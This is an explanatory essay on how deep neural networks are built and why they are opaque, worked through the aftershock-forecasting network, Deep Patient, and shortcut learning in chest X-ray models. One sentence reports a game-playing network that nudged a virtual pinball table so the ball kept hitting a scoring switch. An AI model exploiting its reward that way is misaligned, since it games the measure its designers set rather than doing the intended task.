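# Deep neural networks as scientific tools: how they are made and where their opacity comes from

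## How a deep neural network is made, and what it means to call it opaque

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. A training procedure sets the weights by working through examples. These networks are now common in science. Biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins, meteorologists to forecast the weather, radiologists to read scans, and astronomers to infer the properties of black holes. The people who build a network know all the rules of its training but often cannot say why the trained network gives the answers it does. Scientists and philosophers therefore call neural networks opaque, or black boxes.

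The word "opaque" covers several different difficulties that arise at different stages of making a network. Following one network from its data to its published results helps to tell them apart. The example here is the network that DeVries, Viégas and colleagues built at Harvard and Google to forecast where aftershocks will follow a large earthquake, described in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (*Nature*, August 2018). The network is small, its code and data are public, and other scientists have examined it in detail.

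Seismologists have long had good empirical laws for other features of aftershocks. Omori's law, from 1894, describes how their frequency falls with time, and Båth's law relates the size of the largest aftershock to that of the main earthquake, or mainshock. Locations are harder to predict. The most widely used criterion, the Coulomb failure stress change, estimates whether a mainshock has pushed a nearby fault closer to slipping or further from it. To calculate it, seismologists have to assume the fault's orientation. The Harvard and Google team wanted a criterion that doesn't need this assumption.

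### From earthquakes to numbers

Building a network begins with data, and the modeller makes nearly all the decisions at this stage. DeVries and colleagues started from 199 slip distributions in a public database, each a reconstruction of how far the rock moved on each part of a fault. The 199 cover only 118 mainshocks, because seismologists have reconstructed some earthquakes several times. Around each rupture, the team laid a grid of cubes 5 km on a side, reaching 100 km out and 50 km down. They took the aftershocks from an international catalogue, using those that struck between one second and one year after the mainshock. They labelled a cube 1 if it had at least one aftershock and 0 if it had none. This made forecasting a classification task, in which the network predicts a cube's label from what the mainshock did to that cube.

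To describe what the mainshock did, the team calculated the change in stress at the centre of each cube. Stress at a point is a tensor with six independent numbers, because forces can squeeze, stretch and shear the rock in different directions. The network received twelve inputs: the absolute values of those six numbers and the negatives of those absolute values.

These choices determine a lot before training starts. Nobody measures such stresses. *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019), a critique of the study, points out that the values depend on assumptions, such as the crust being a uniform elastic body, and on slip reconstructions with large uncertainties. Taking absolute values discards the sign of each stress component, and the Coulomb criterion depends on signs. The six negative copies add no information, because a weight a on a number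 and a weight b on its negative are equivalent to a single weight a − b on the number. Six inputs would have allowed the same functions with 300 fewer weights. The network also receives each cube alone, with no information about its neighbours, position or distance from the fault except what the stresses reflect.

### Architecture and loss

Next the modeller lays out the network. This one has six hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 50 units each. A unit in the first layer computes tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + b), where the x's are the twelve inputs, the w's are the unit's adjustable weights and b is its bias, which is also adjustable. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The layers need a nonlinear function like this because a stack of purely linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Units in the later layers do the same with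 the 50 outputs of the layer before, and one last unit turns the final 50 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which anyone who knows the layout can count.

| Part of the network | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 12 × 50 = 600 | 50 | 650 |
| Hidden layers two to six | 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 | 5 × 50 = 250 | 5 × 2,550 = 12,750 |
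| Output unit | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Whole network | 13,150 | 301 | 13,451 |

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, lists what the modeller settles in this way: the inputs and their representation, the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and the functions inside the units. These settings, and others that govern the training run, are called hyperparameters. By contrast, nobody chooses the values of the 13,451 parameters.

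The modeller chooses the loss function, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are during training. DeVries and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions. If the network gives a cube the score p, the loss is −ln p if the cube had an aftershock and −ln(1 − p) if it had none. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.105 if there was an aftershock and 2.303 if there wasn't, so confident mistakes raise the loss heavily. The formula contains no terms for faults, rock or friction.

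The training data held about 4.74 million cubes, of which only 85,850, or 1.8 per cent, had an aftershock. A network that predicted no aftershocks anywhere would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the team left out most of the empty cubes during training, so that cubes with and without aftershocks appeared in similar numbers. Leaving them out also changes what the scores mean. The real data have 54 empty cubes for every cube with an aftershock, so a score of 0.5 from a network trained on an even mixture corresponds, if the network is otherwise well calibrated, to a real chance of about 2 per cent.

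### Training, worked by hand

Training begins with random values for all the parameters. The computer runs some examples through the network, calculates the loss, and then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus to find how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. This backward calculation is backpropagation. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with other examples. The size of the shift depends on a hyperparameter, the learning rate. (DeVries and colleagues used a variant, Adadelta, that adapts the step size as it goes.)

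A model with one parameter, w, can illustrate the procedure. The model predicts ŷ = wx, and the loss is the squared error (ŷ − y)². The parameter starts at w = 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x, so each step replaces w with w − 0.1 × 2(wx − y)x. The two training examples are (x = 2, y = 3) and (x = 1, y = 0).

If the example (2, 3) comes first, the model predicts 1, the slope is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, and w rises by 0.8 to 1.3. On the next example, (1, 0), the model predicts 1.3, the slope is 2.6, and w falls by 0.26 to 1.04. In the reverse order, (1, 0) has a slope of 1 and lowers w to 0.4. The example (2, 3) then has a slope of 2 × (0.8 − 3) × 2 = −8.8 and raises w to 1.28.

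| Order of the examples | w after the first step | w after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), then (1, 0) | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| (1, 0), then (2, 3) | 0.40 | 1.28 |

Both runs used the same data, starting value and rule, but they produced different models. For the input 10, one predicts 10.4 and the other 12.8. They differ because the first example in each run changes the model before the modeller uses the second. If the modeller instead adds the two slopes before taking a step, the order doesn't matter. The slopes −8 and 1 sum to −7, and w becomes 1.2, which in this case is also the value with the smallest total loss.

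Further passes through the data do not bring the two runs together either. With the order and the learning rate held fixed, the first run settles at about 1.14 after each full pass and the second at about 1.43. If modellers let the learning rate shrink during training, both runs of a model this simple would approach 1.2. Runs of a deep network are not guaranteed to converge in this way, because the loss has many low places and an early step can determine which one the later steps approach. Large training sets do not fit into one step, so the computer processes the examples in small batches, usually in random order. The trained network can therefore depend on the random seed that sets this order and the starting weights.

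According to Sullivan, the modeller chooses the method for correcting errors at this stage, relying on a large body of knowledge about which methods work. But the modeller cannot predict which features of the data will weigh most or interpret how the procedure arrived at particular weights.

### Validation, regularisation and testing

A network with enough parameters can fit its training examples closely, including their accidental patterns, and then fail on new examples. This is called overfitting. One defence is to hold back some of the training data as a validation set and track the loss on it during training. When the validation loss stops falling while the training loss keeps falling, the network has begun to fit accidental patterns. Modellers also use the validation set to compare hyperparameter settings, such as four layers and six.

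The other defence is regularisation, which is any change to training that makes overfitting harder. A common form adds a penalty for large weights. In the one-parameter model, adding w² to the total loss of the two examples moves the best value of w from 1.2 to 1.0, which makes the weight smaller but the fit to the data slightly worse. Sullivan describes another form, dropout, in which the computer leaves out randomly chosen weights or units in each round of training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout also further removes the modeller from the details, because chance decides which parts of the network are in use in each round.

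For validation, DeVries and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training cubes that had aftershocks and an equal number that had none. These cubes came from the same earthquakes as the rest of the training data, and neighbouring cubes in one earthquake have much the same stresses, so this check reveals little about how the network will do on a new earthquake. The final test was stricter because the team had split the data by mainshock, training on about three quarters of the earthquakes and keeping the remaining quarter, 57 slip distributions, for the test alone. Every test of this kind assumes that a model that fits a large enough set of examples well will also fit new ones well, which Sullivan calls the inductive learning hypothesis. She requires the training and test data to have similar distributions, and the same has to hold for later cases.

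The test used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen cube with an aftershock a higher score than a randomly chosen cube without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.849 and the Coulomb criterion 0.583. The network's AUC for individual earthquakes ranged from 0.765 for Chi-Chi in Taiwan (1999) to 0.956 for Kobe in Japan (1995). The team also shuffled the aftershock locations 5,000 times for each test case to see how often chance would do as well. The average P value was 0.026, and only four of the 57 cases had a P value above 0.1.

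The network does less well on precision, the share of flagged cubes that really had an aftershock. With a threshold of 0.5, precision was 6 per cent for the network and 3 per cent for the Coulomb criterion. This is consistent with the network's AUC, which measures only how well it ranks cubes. Even a good ranking gives many false alarms when aftershocks are rare.

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, challenged the split between training and test data. He re-ran the published code and reported in *aftershocks issues* that the network scored higher on the test set than on the training set. He also got similar results from 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million. He suspected leakage, meaning that information from the test cases had got into training. DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade replied that his concerns had no scientific foundation, and *Nature* declined to print a correction,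 according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). A higher test score is a fair reason to look for leakage but does not prove it, because results varied so much between earthquakes that the quarter of mainshocks in the test set could have been easier by luck. The similar results from 1,500 rows are more informative, because they suggest that the pattern in the data is simple.

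Work on the aftershock network ended with the test, but many larger networks go through one more stage. Modellers first train a general model on a very large body of data (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards that they choose (fine-tuning). Gradient descent again determines which of the existing parameters change and by how much.

### One neuron in place of six layers

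In April 2019 Mignan and Broccardo, both then in Zurich, put the suspicion of simplicity to the test. They first repeated the original result with the deep network and then replaced the network with a single unit. Its only input x was the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components, and its output was

Pr(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)]).

Statisticians call this formula logistic regression. It has two free parameters, β₀ and β₁. *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, a reply published in *Nature* in October 2019, reported that the formula reached an AUC of 0.85 and a precision of 5.4 per cent on the same data, matching the deep network in the reply's own tests.

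They then dropped the stresses altogether. A single unit given only the distance r from the cube to the rupture and the average slip d of the mainshock, both in metres, did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.86. Its formula has three fitted numbers, and the sum inside the exponential is 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d. A reader can see from this formula how the model behaves, but can't read the deep network's 13,451 parameters in the same way. The score falls with distance and rises with slip. For a slip of 1 m, it crosses 0.5 at about 24 km from the rupture. Because 1.16 is half of 2.32, that distance grows with the square root of the slip, so a slip of 4 m doubles it.

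Depth brought nothing here because the inputs were few and had no spatial pattern for the layers to build up. Each cube counted as a separate example, so the data formed a plain table of twelve columns and a label. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, compares the task with recognizing handwritten digits, a standard exercise for beginners in which each example has 784 inputs, one for every pixel, and two hidden layers suffice. The aftershock network had six hidden layers for its twelve inputs. Seismologists also already knew that the density of aftershocks falls off with distance from the rupture roughly as a power law.

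Meade replied that this was not new and called the close match between the network and a simpler model "a core result of our paper". His reply has some support in the original article, which compares the network's forecast with 40 simple quantities. Three of them each account for more than 98 per cent of the variation in the forecast: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (a measure of how strongly stress distorts a material) and the sum of absolute values that Mignan and Broccardo later used. The article also gives AUC scores of about 0.847 for each of the first two, compared with 0.849 for the network. In a further check that left out the deepest cubes, both scored slightly higher than the network.

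There is little left to dispute about accuracy, but it is still an open question whether the network helped anyone find these quantities. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends this use of opaque models in general, with an example from knot theory. Mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements. It was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and an analysis of the inputs showed that its predictions depended mostly on three of the measurements. The mathematicians then formed a conjecture about those three. In cases like this, researchers use the network only as a guide to where to look, and the result depends on a proof that doesn't refer to the network.

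By that standard the aftershock network could have justified its use, but according to Mignan and Broccardo, members of the same team had already published a ranking of simple stress quantities in 2017. In that ranking, the ones that the network later "identified" had AUC scores of about 0.85. The network's lead over the older theory may also be partly an artefact. Mignan suspects that the Coulomb criterion would score near 0.85 too if one assumed that the mainshock relieves all the regional stress, though he calls this speculation.

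The episode fits a wider pattern. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, reviewed 77 studies, nearly all of which reported success. Only 47 per cent compared the network with any baseline, and in most of those the baseline was another machine learning method applied to the same data. As of 2019, simpler models seemed to forecast earthquakes at least as well as neural networks, and no method was much use for forecasting large ones.

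### Kinds of opacity

Most of the later discussion starts from a definition the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave when writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements that matter for trusting its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, cannot know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to the knower, so a process too long for any human to survey might not be opaque to a being with more time and memory.

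To forecast a single cube, the aftershock network carries out 13,150 multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person could do them by hand in about 37 hours and get the same score, but would understand the reason for it no better. The length of the calculation is therefore only part of the problem. Duede observes that such networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since all the weights can be inspected. But scientists lack a translation of the weights into terms that mean something in seismology. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) gives a similar diagnosis. Humphreys' opacity does apply to some machine learning, and it is one cause of the difficulties that scientists report. Another is that researchers so far lack informative descriptions of these models at a higher level than single weights.

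Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, insist that the procedure for training a network is not mysterious. Students write their own versions of backpropagation in introductory courses. The trained network is opaque, however, because nobody can state the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.

Philosophers have recently refined this division with two terms. A network is training-opaque when experts cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its parameters. It is inference-opaque when they cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. A network can be training-opaque even when its training procedure is fully understood, as the hand-worked example shows. We know the rule that produced w = 1.04, but the rule and the data alone do not determine that number, because it also depends on the order of the examples.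 Two examples can be ordered in only two ways, but ten can be ordered in 3,628,800. A computer with a complete record of the run can replay it exactly, but the replay falls far short of explaining what each example contributed.

The same toy model shows that one kind of opacity can occur without the other. It is easy to explain why ŷ = 1.04x gives 10.4 for the input 10, regardless of how w got its value. In a deep network both kinds usually occur together, although, according to one argument, inference-opacity comes from the network's size and training-opacity from the dependence of training on the order of the data. Mignan and Broccardo's single unit has neither kind. Its few coefficients can be read like those of any other formula, and since the loss of a logistic regression normally has a single lowest point, a careful fit reaches the same coefficients whatever the order of the data.

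DeVries and colleagues reduced the inference-opacity of their network when they matched its forecasts to known stress quantities. But the 98 per cent figure for this match comes from idealised faults that the team made up, with uniform slip, so the match may not be as close for a real rupture with a complicated shape.

A closely related pair of terms, how-opacity and what-opacity, draws a slightly different distinction. How-opacity concerns how a network changes in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network has picked up from the data, such as a combination of inputs that scientists have no name for, and therefore which things in the world its success depends on. Scientists can study each separately. They can study how a network learns by following its layers through training on arbitrary patterns. To study what a network had learned, physicists have removed one measured quantity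 at a time from collision data and watched how far its performance dropped.

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished between opacity that comes from an algorithm's scale and complexity, opacity to people without technical training, and opacity that a company or state creates on purpose by keeping its methods secret. Publishing the methods removes only the deliberate kind. The aftershock network had no deliberate opacity, since its code, the earthquake database and the aftershock catalogue were all freely available. This allowed Shah to re-run the network and Mignan and Broccardo to build a rival on the same data, but it did not make the 13,451 parameters easier to interpret.

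Some hidden details are harmless. Sullivan gives the example of a climate model that has to compute factorials. A program can do this in two quite different ways, and a climate scientist need not know which one it uses, because the result is the same. She calls this kind of gap in knowledge an implementation black box, and she holds that black boxes come in levels. At the highest level, one knows only the inputs and outputs. Neural networks are not that opaque, since the modeller knows how the network was built, trained and tested, and can probe it indirectly afterwards. In her view, the greater obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a network is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting what the model has learned to real causes or dependencies.

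### How much control scientists keep

Opacity describes what scientists do not know, which leaves open what they can still do. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) addresses this question with the concept of epistemic control, which he adapts from the debate on autonomous weapons. Scientists have epistemic control over a tool to the extent that two conditions hold. The tracking condition is that the tool responds to the standards of the field and scientists can establish that it does. The tracing condition is that at least some scientists can explain, in the terms of their discipline, how the tool reached its result.

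Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction, the standard laboratory method for copying DNA. Biologists check every step against accepted benchmarks (tracking) and can tell how the final product came about (tracing). Both conditions come in degrees, and so does control. Control does not guarantee success, because a tool that is easy to check may still be bad, but scientists are more likely to notice if it is.

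Humphreys was pessimistic about this. He held that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", and that neural networks do so more radically than earlier instruments. A telescope extends human sight, and astronomers can describe what it does in their own terms. The computer produces a neural network's internal representations. They are also distributed, meaning that many units together represent each feature and each unit helps represent many features. Some may not correspond to any human concept. If scientists cannot translate such representations into the language of their field, they cannot check them against its standards or follow how they lead to a result.

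Ratti accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. He first objects that the loss of control depends on the goal. Cancer biologists who want to explain a tumour look for a mechanism whose parts, activities and organisation they can describe, and a large opaque model does not supply one. Biologists who want to sort tumours into molecular types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, and for that purpose the tracking condition holds. He also objects that Humphreys reduces the whole system to its internal representations. Before and after training, people define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as good performance, and these decisions require judgement. For example, raising a model's precision (the share of the cases it flags that are real) often lowers its recall (the share of real cases that it finds), so somebody has to decide how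 much each should count.

The aftershock network supports the first objection better than the second. Seismologists could check its forecasts against the catalogue and rival models without examining its weights, and this is how they found its weakness. To gain insight into what triggers aftershocks, the purpose its makers stressed, they had to compare the network's output with quantities they already understood. The many human decisions were open to inspection, such as the use of absolute values as inputs, six layers, AUC as the main score, and the Coulomb criterion as the main rival. Such decisions give a team real control over how a network is made, but the team can choose every setting with care and still not know what function training has produced. In this case, comparing the network with the simplest model that might do the same job restored control, though the original team had not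 made that comparison central.

Ratti argues that machine learning also brings its own norms into a discipline. Because large models classify and predict well but don't reveal mechanisms, molecular biologists who adopt them come under pressure to value prediction above the explanations their field used to seek. The exchange over aftershocks shows a trace of the same pressure. When *Nature* turned down Shah's request for a correction, it told him that DeVries and colleagues cared mainly about insight into the natural world and less about the details of the algorithm. Yet the evidence that got the paper into the news was its score of 0.849, against 0.583, and a model with two parameters could match the higher score.

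## Medical records and X-rays: what a network takes from its data

The aftershock network had twelve inputs, all chosen by its makers. Hospital data are harder to survey because a patient's record can draw on tens of thousands of codes and terms, and even a small X-ray image has some 50,000 pixels. Training can use any pattern in these data that lowers the loss. Some patterns come from the disease, and others from the hospital, the scanner or the habits of doctors. A good test score does not show which kind a network relies on.

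### Compressing 700,000 patient records

Deep Patient, built at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, was an early attempt to apply deep learning to whole medical records. Until then, an expert usually picked the clinical variables for a model of one disease. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) instead trained a network to learn a single description of each patient that could be used for many diseases.

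They began with about 1.2 million patients who had at least one coded diagnosis. The task was to predict new diagnoses in 2014 from records up to the end of 2013. For each patient, the team counted the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. Software extracted medical terms from doctors' free-text notes, dropped those that the doctor had negated and marked those that referred to family history. A statistical method called topic modelling then summarised each patient's notes as a mixture of 300 topics, which are groups of terms that tend to occur together. The team discarded any descriptor that appeared in more than 80 per cent of patients or in fewer than five patients. That left 41,072 numbers per patient, scaled between 0 and 1, and about 99 per cent of them were zero.

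The network that compressed these lists was a stack of autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a smaller layer, so nobody has to label the data. If x is a patient's list, the encoder computes y = s(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b the biases, and s is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The decoder computes z = s(Wᵀy + b′), using the same weights in the opposite direction. The loss measures how far the reconstruction z is from x:

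L(x, z) = −Σₖ [xₖ ln zₖ + (1 − xₖ) ln(1 − zₖ)].

This is the same cross-entropy used for the aftershock network, summed over all the entries in the list. Because y has only 500 numbers, the encoder cannot just copy x and has to use regularities, such as drugs and diagnoses that go together. Miotto and colleagues also set randomly chosen entries to zero before encoding and scored the result against the complete list. The network therefore had to fill in blanks, which are common in real records because nobody wrote down a drug or a diagnosis.

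After training one autoencoder, the team used its 500 outputs as the input for a second, and the second's outputs as the input for a third. The three encoders together have about 21 million parameters, nearly all in the first layer. The team trained them on data from about 700,000 patients, without any information about the patients' later diseases.

To turn the 500 numbers into predictions, the team used data from another 200,000 patients to train a separate classifier for each disease, a random forest of 100 decision trees. They tested these classifiers on 76,214 further patients and 78 diseases, after a physician had removed conditions that depend mainly on behaviour or outside events, such as HIV and injuries. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of forest on the raw lists and on the output of four older compression methods.

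| Description of the patient | AUC | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.084 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.072 |
| k-means clustering | 0.672 | 0.887 | 0.093 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.695 | 0.882 | 0.101 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.696 | 0.879 | 0.104 |
| Deep Patient | 0.773 | 0.929 | 0.181 |

The F-score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The patients and the type of classifier were the same in every row, so the gain came from the compression. Deep Patient had the highest AUC for every disease except cancer of the brain and nervous system. Its AUC was 0.907 for diabetes with complications and 0.853 for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict.

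The accuracy column deserves less weight, although Sullivan cites the 15 per cent improvement it shows. Most patients develop at most a few of the 78 diseases in a year. Those with a diagnosis in the first 180 days had about two new diseases each, so a perfect system making five guesses per patient would have got only 37 per cent of its guesses right. With so few diagnoses, a rule that never predicted any disease would have been roughly 97 per cent accurate. Deep Patient's single best guess for these patients is more informative. It was right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a guess based on the raw records.

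Joel Dudley, one of the network's makers, said of such models, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The paper left for later work which rules the network had found and whether any were new. The network's failures give some indication of what it had learned. For high blood pressure, diabetes without complications and disorders of blood fats, every method had an AUC below 0.6. Miotto and colleagues traced this partly to their encoding, which recorded how often a patient had a laboratory test but not the result. Doctors order the tests for these conditions at routine check-ups, so the number of tests hardly distinguishes the sick from the healthy.

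The same explanation casts doubt on some of the successes. Where the number of tests did help, the reason may be that a doctor already suspected something. Sullivan concludes that the model partly tracks proxies for disease, such as earlier decisions to run a diagnostic test. A forecast based on such proxies can be accurate but add little to what the patient's doctor knew. All the patients came from one hospital system, so the proxies may not work elsewhere.

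### X-rays that give away the hospital

Two years later, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), a team that included researchers at Mount Sinai, tested for this problem in images. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, in which small filters slide across the image and respond to the same pattern anywhere in it. Their network had about 7 million parameters and had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table gives its AUC for pneumonia on patients who were not in the training data.

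| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained at one of the two large hospitals did worse at the other. More surprisingly, the network trained on X-rays from both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but only 0.733 on one hospital's X-rays and 0.805 on the other's.

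The difference in how common pneumonia was explains this result. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2 per cent of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent in the NIH data. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled these images also counted a case as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

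In roughly 73 per cent of the pairs used to calculate AUC in the pooled test set, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all these pairs right without any information about the lungs. In about 25 per cent of the pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule produces a tie, which counts as half. The rule is wrong only for the remaining 2 per cent, so its AUC should be about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues tried it, it scored 0.861.

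A network can apply such a rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty, so the network could still have identified the hospital if the corners had been cropped.

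This showed that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a shortcut. To find out whether it did, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
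|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the networks scored higher on images from the same two hospitals and lower on images from Indiana. Because the rest of the design stayed fixed, this is good evidence that the difference in prevalence caused the networks to rely on which hospital an image came from. The size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals also did best in Indiana, so it may have learned something about lungs from the pooled data as well as the shortcut.

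The team stopped training when the validation score stopped improving, and the networks did well on new patients from the same hospitals, so none of this is overfitting in the usual sense. The usual test did not expose the problem because the test images contained the same shortcut as the training images.

The same difficulty arises when a network is trained for use at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, compared with 32.8 per cent in the emergency department), so a network could use the make of scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

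### COVID-19, and what saliency maps reveal

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Several teams had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe this design as close to the worst possible. With it, any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, coincides perfectly with the disease.

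To study the effect, they built a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. A second dataset looked safer because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second also did much worse on the first.

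DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. One was the size of the network, but a smaller network and a logistic regression on ready-made image features also showed the gap. Another was the labels, because a patient can test positive for the virus and have clear lungs. The gap remained when the team counted only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

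They then used saliency maps to examine what the networks were using. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influence a network's output. Researchers usually calculate this influence by working backwards through the layers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, the left and right markers, and arrows added for publication. Radiologists don't normally use any of these to look for COVID-19.

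Such a map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what about them matters. A bright patch over the lungs could reflect fluid or the scanner's contrast setting, so the team added two other methods. They trained a generative adversarial network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The team also edited X-rays by hand. Giving a negative image the marker from a positive one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, probably because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

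The edited images are the firmest evidence, because they test a specific suspicion by changing one thing. The saliency maps were valuable mainly for suggesting what to change. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a map that left a network's strategy unclear. The network scored better than humans at a pinball video game, and the map highlighted the score multipliers but not the flippers. Only further analysis showed that the network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled over a scoring switch again and again, which would have ended the game on a real machine.

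Testing a network at new hospitals exposes shortcuts that fail there, but some shortcuts work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can improve its predictions by recognising men, without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues mention the clearer case of collapsed lungs. Many patients with this diagnosis already have a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It could then do well at every hospital but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

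Later work also checks the datasets themselves for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks, called detectives, that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can rule out only those shortcuts for which someone has built a detective.

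*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduced free software that checks large collections of X-rays and flags images for human review. Its developers still consider shortcuts a major reason why so few of these models have been fit for clinical use. They note that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and particular architectures, and that more data do not necessarily eliminate it. It also occurs outside medicine, and critics have made a similar charge against Centaur, a language model tuned to predict human choices.

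### Sullivan's case for the link

These studies bear on a dispute about whether scientists can understand anything in the world through a network they do not understand. Sullivan argues that they can if link uncertainty is low, and supports this by comparing models whose links to the world differ in strength.

She begins with a completely transparent model. Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but at first the model did not explain why real cities are segregated, because nobody had evidence that such preferences about neighbours determine where people live. It gave only a how-possibly explanation, an account of one way segregation could come about. Many years later, limited evidence appeared that such preferences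 are an actual cause. That evidence improved our understanding of cities, although the model was no more transparent than before.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One, published in 2017, classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, and they decide on that basis whether to take a biopsy. The link is therefore strong, and the network can help explain why a particular mole needs attention. (It was trained mainly on white skin and is unreliable on other skin, which in her view narrows the understanding without removing it.)

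Deep Patient is an intermediate case. It shows that one model can predict many diseases from records alone, and it points to correlations worth studying. But medicine often lacks an account of why certain patients fall ill, so the model cannot yet explain why a given patient develops schizophrenia.

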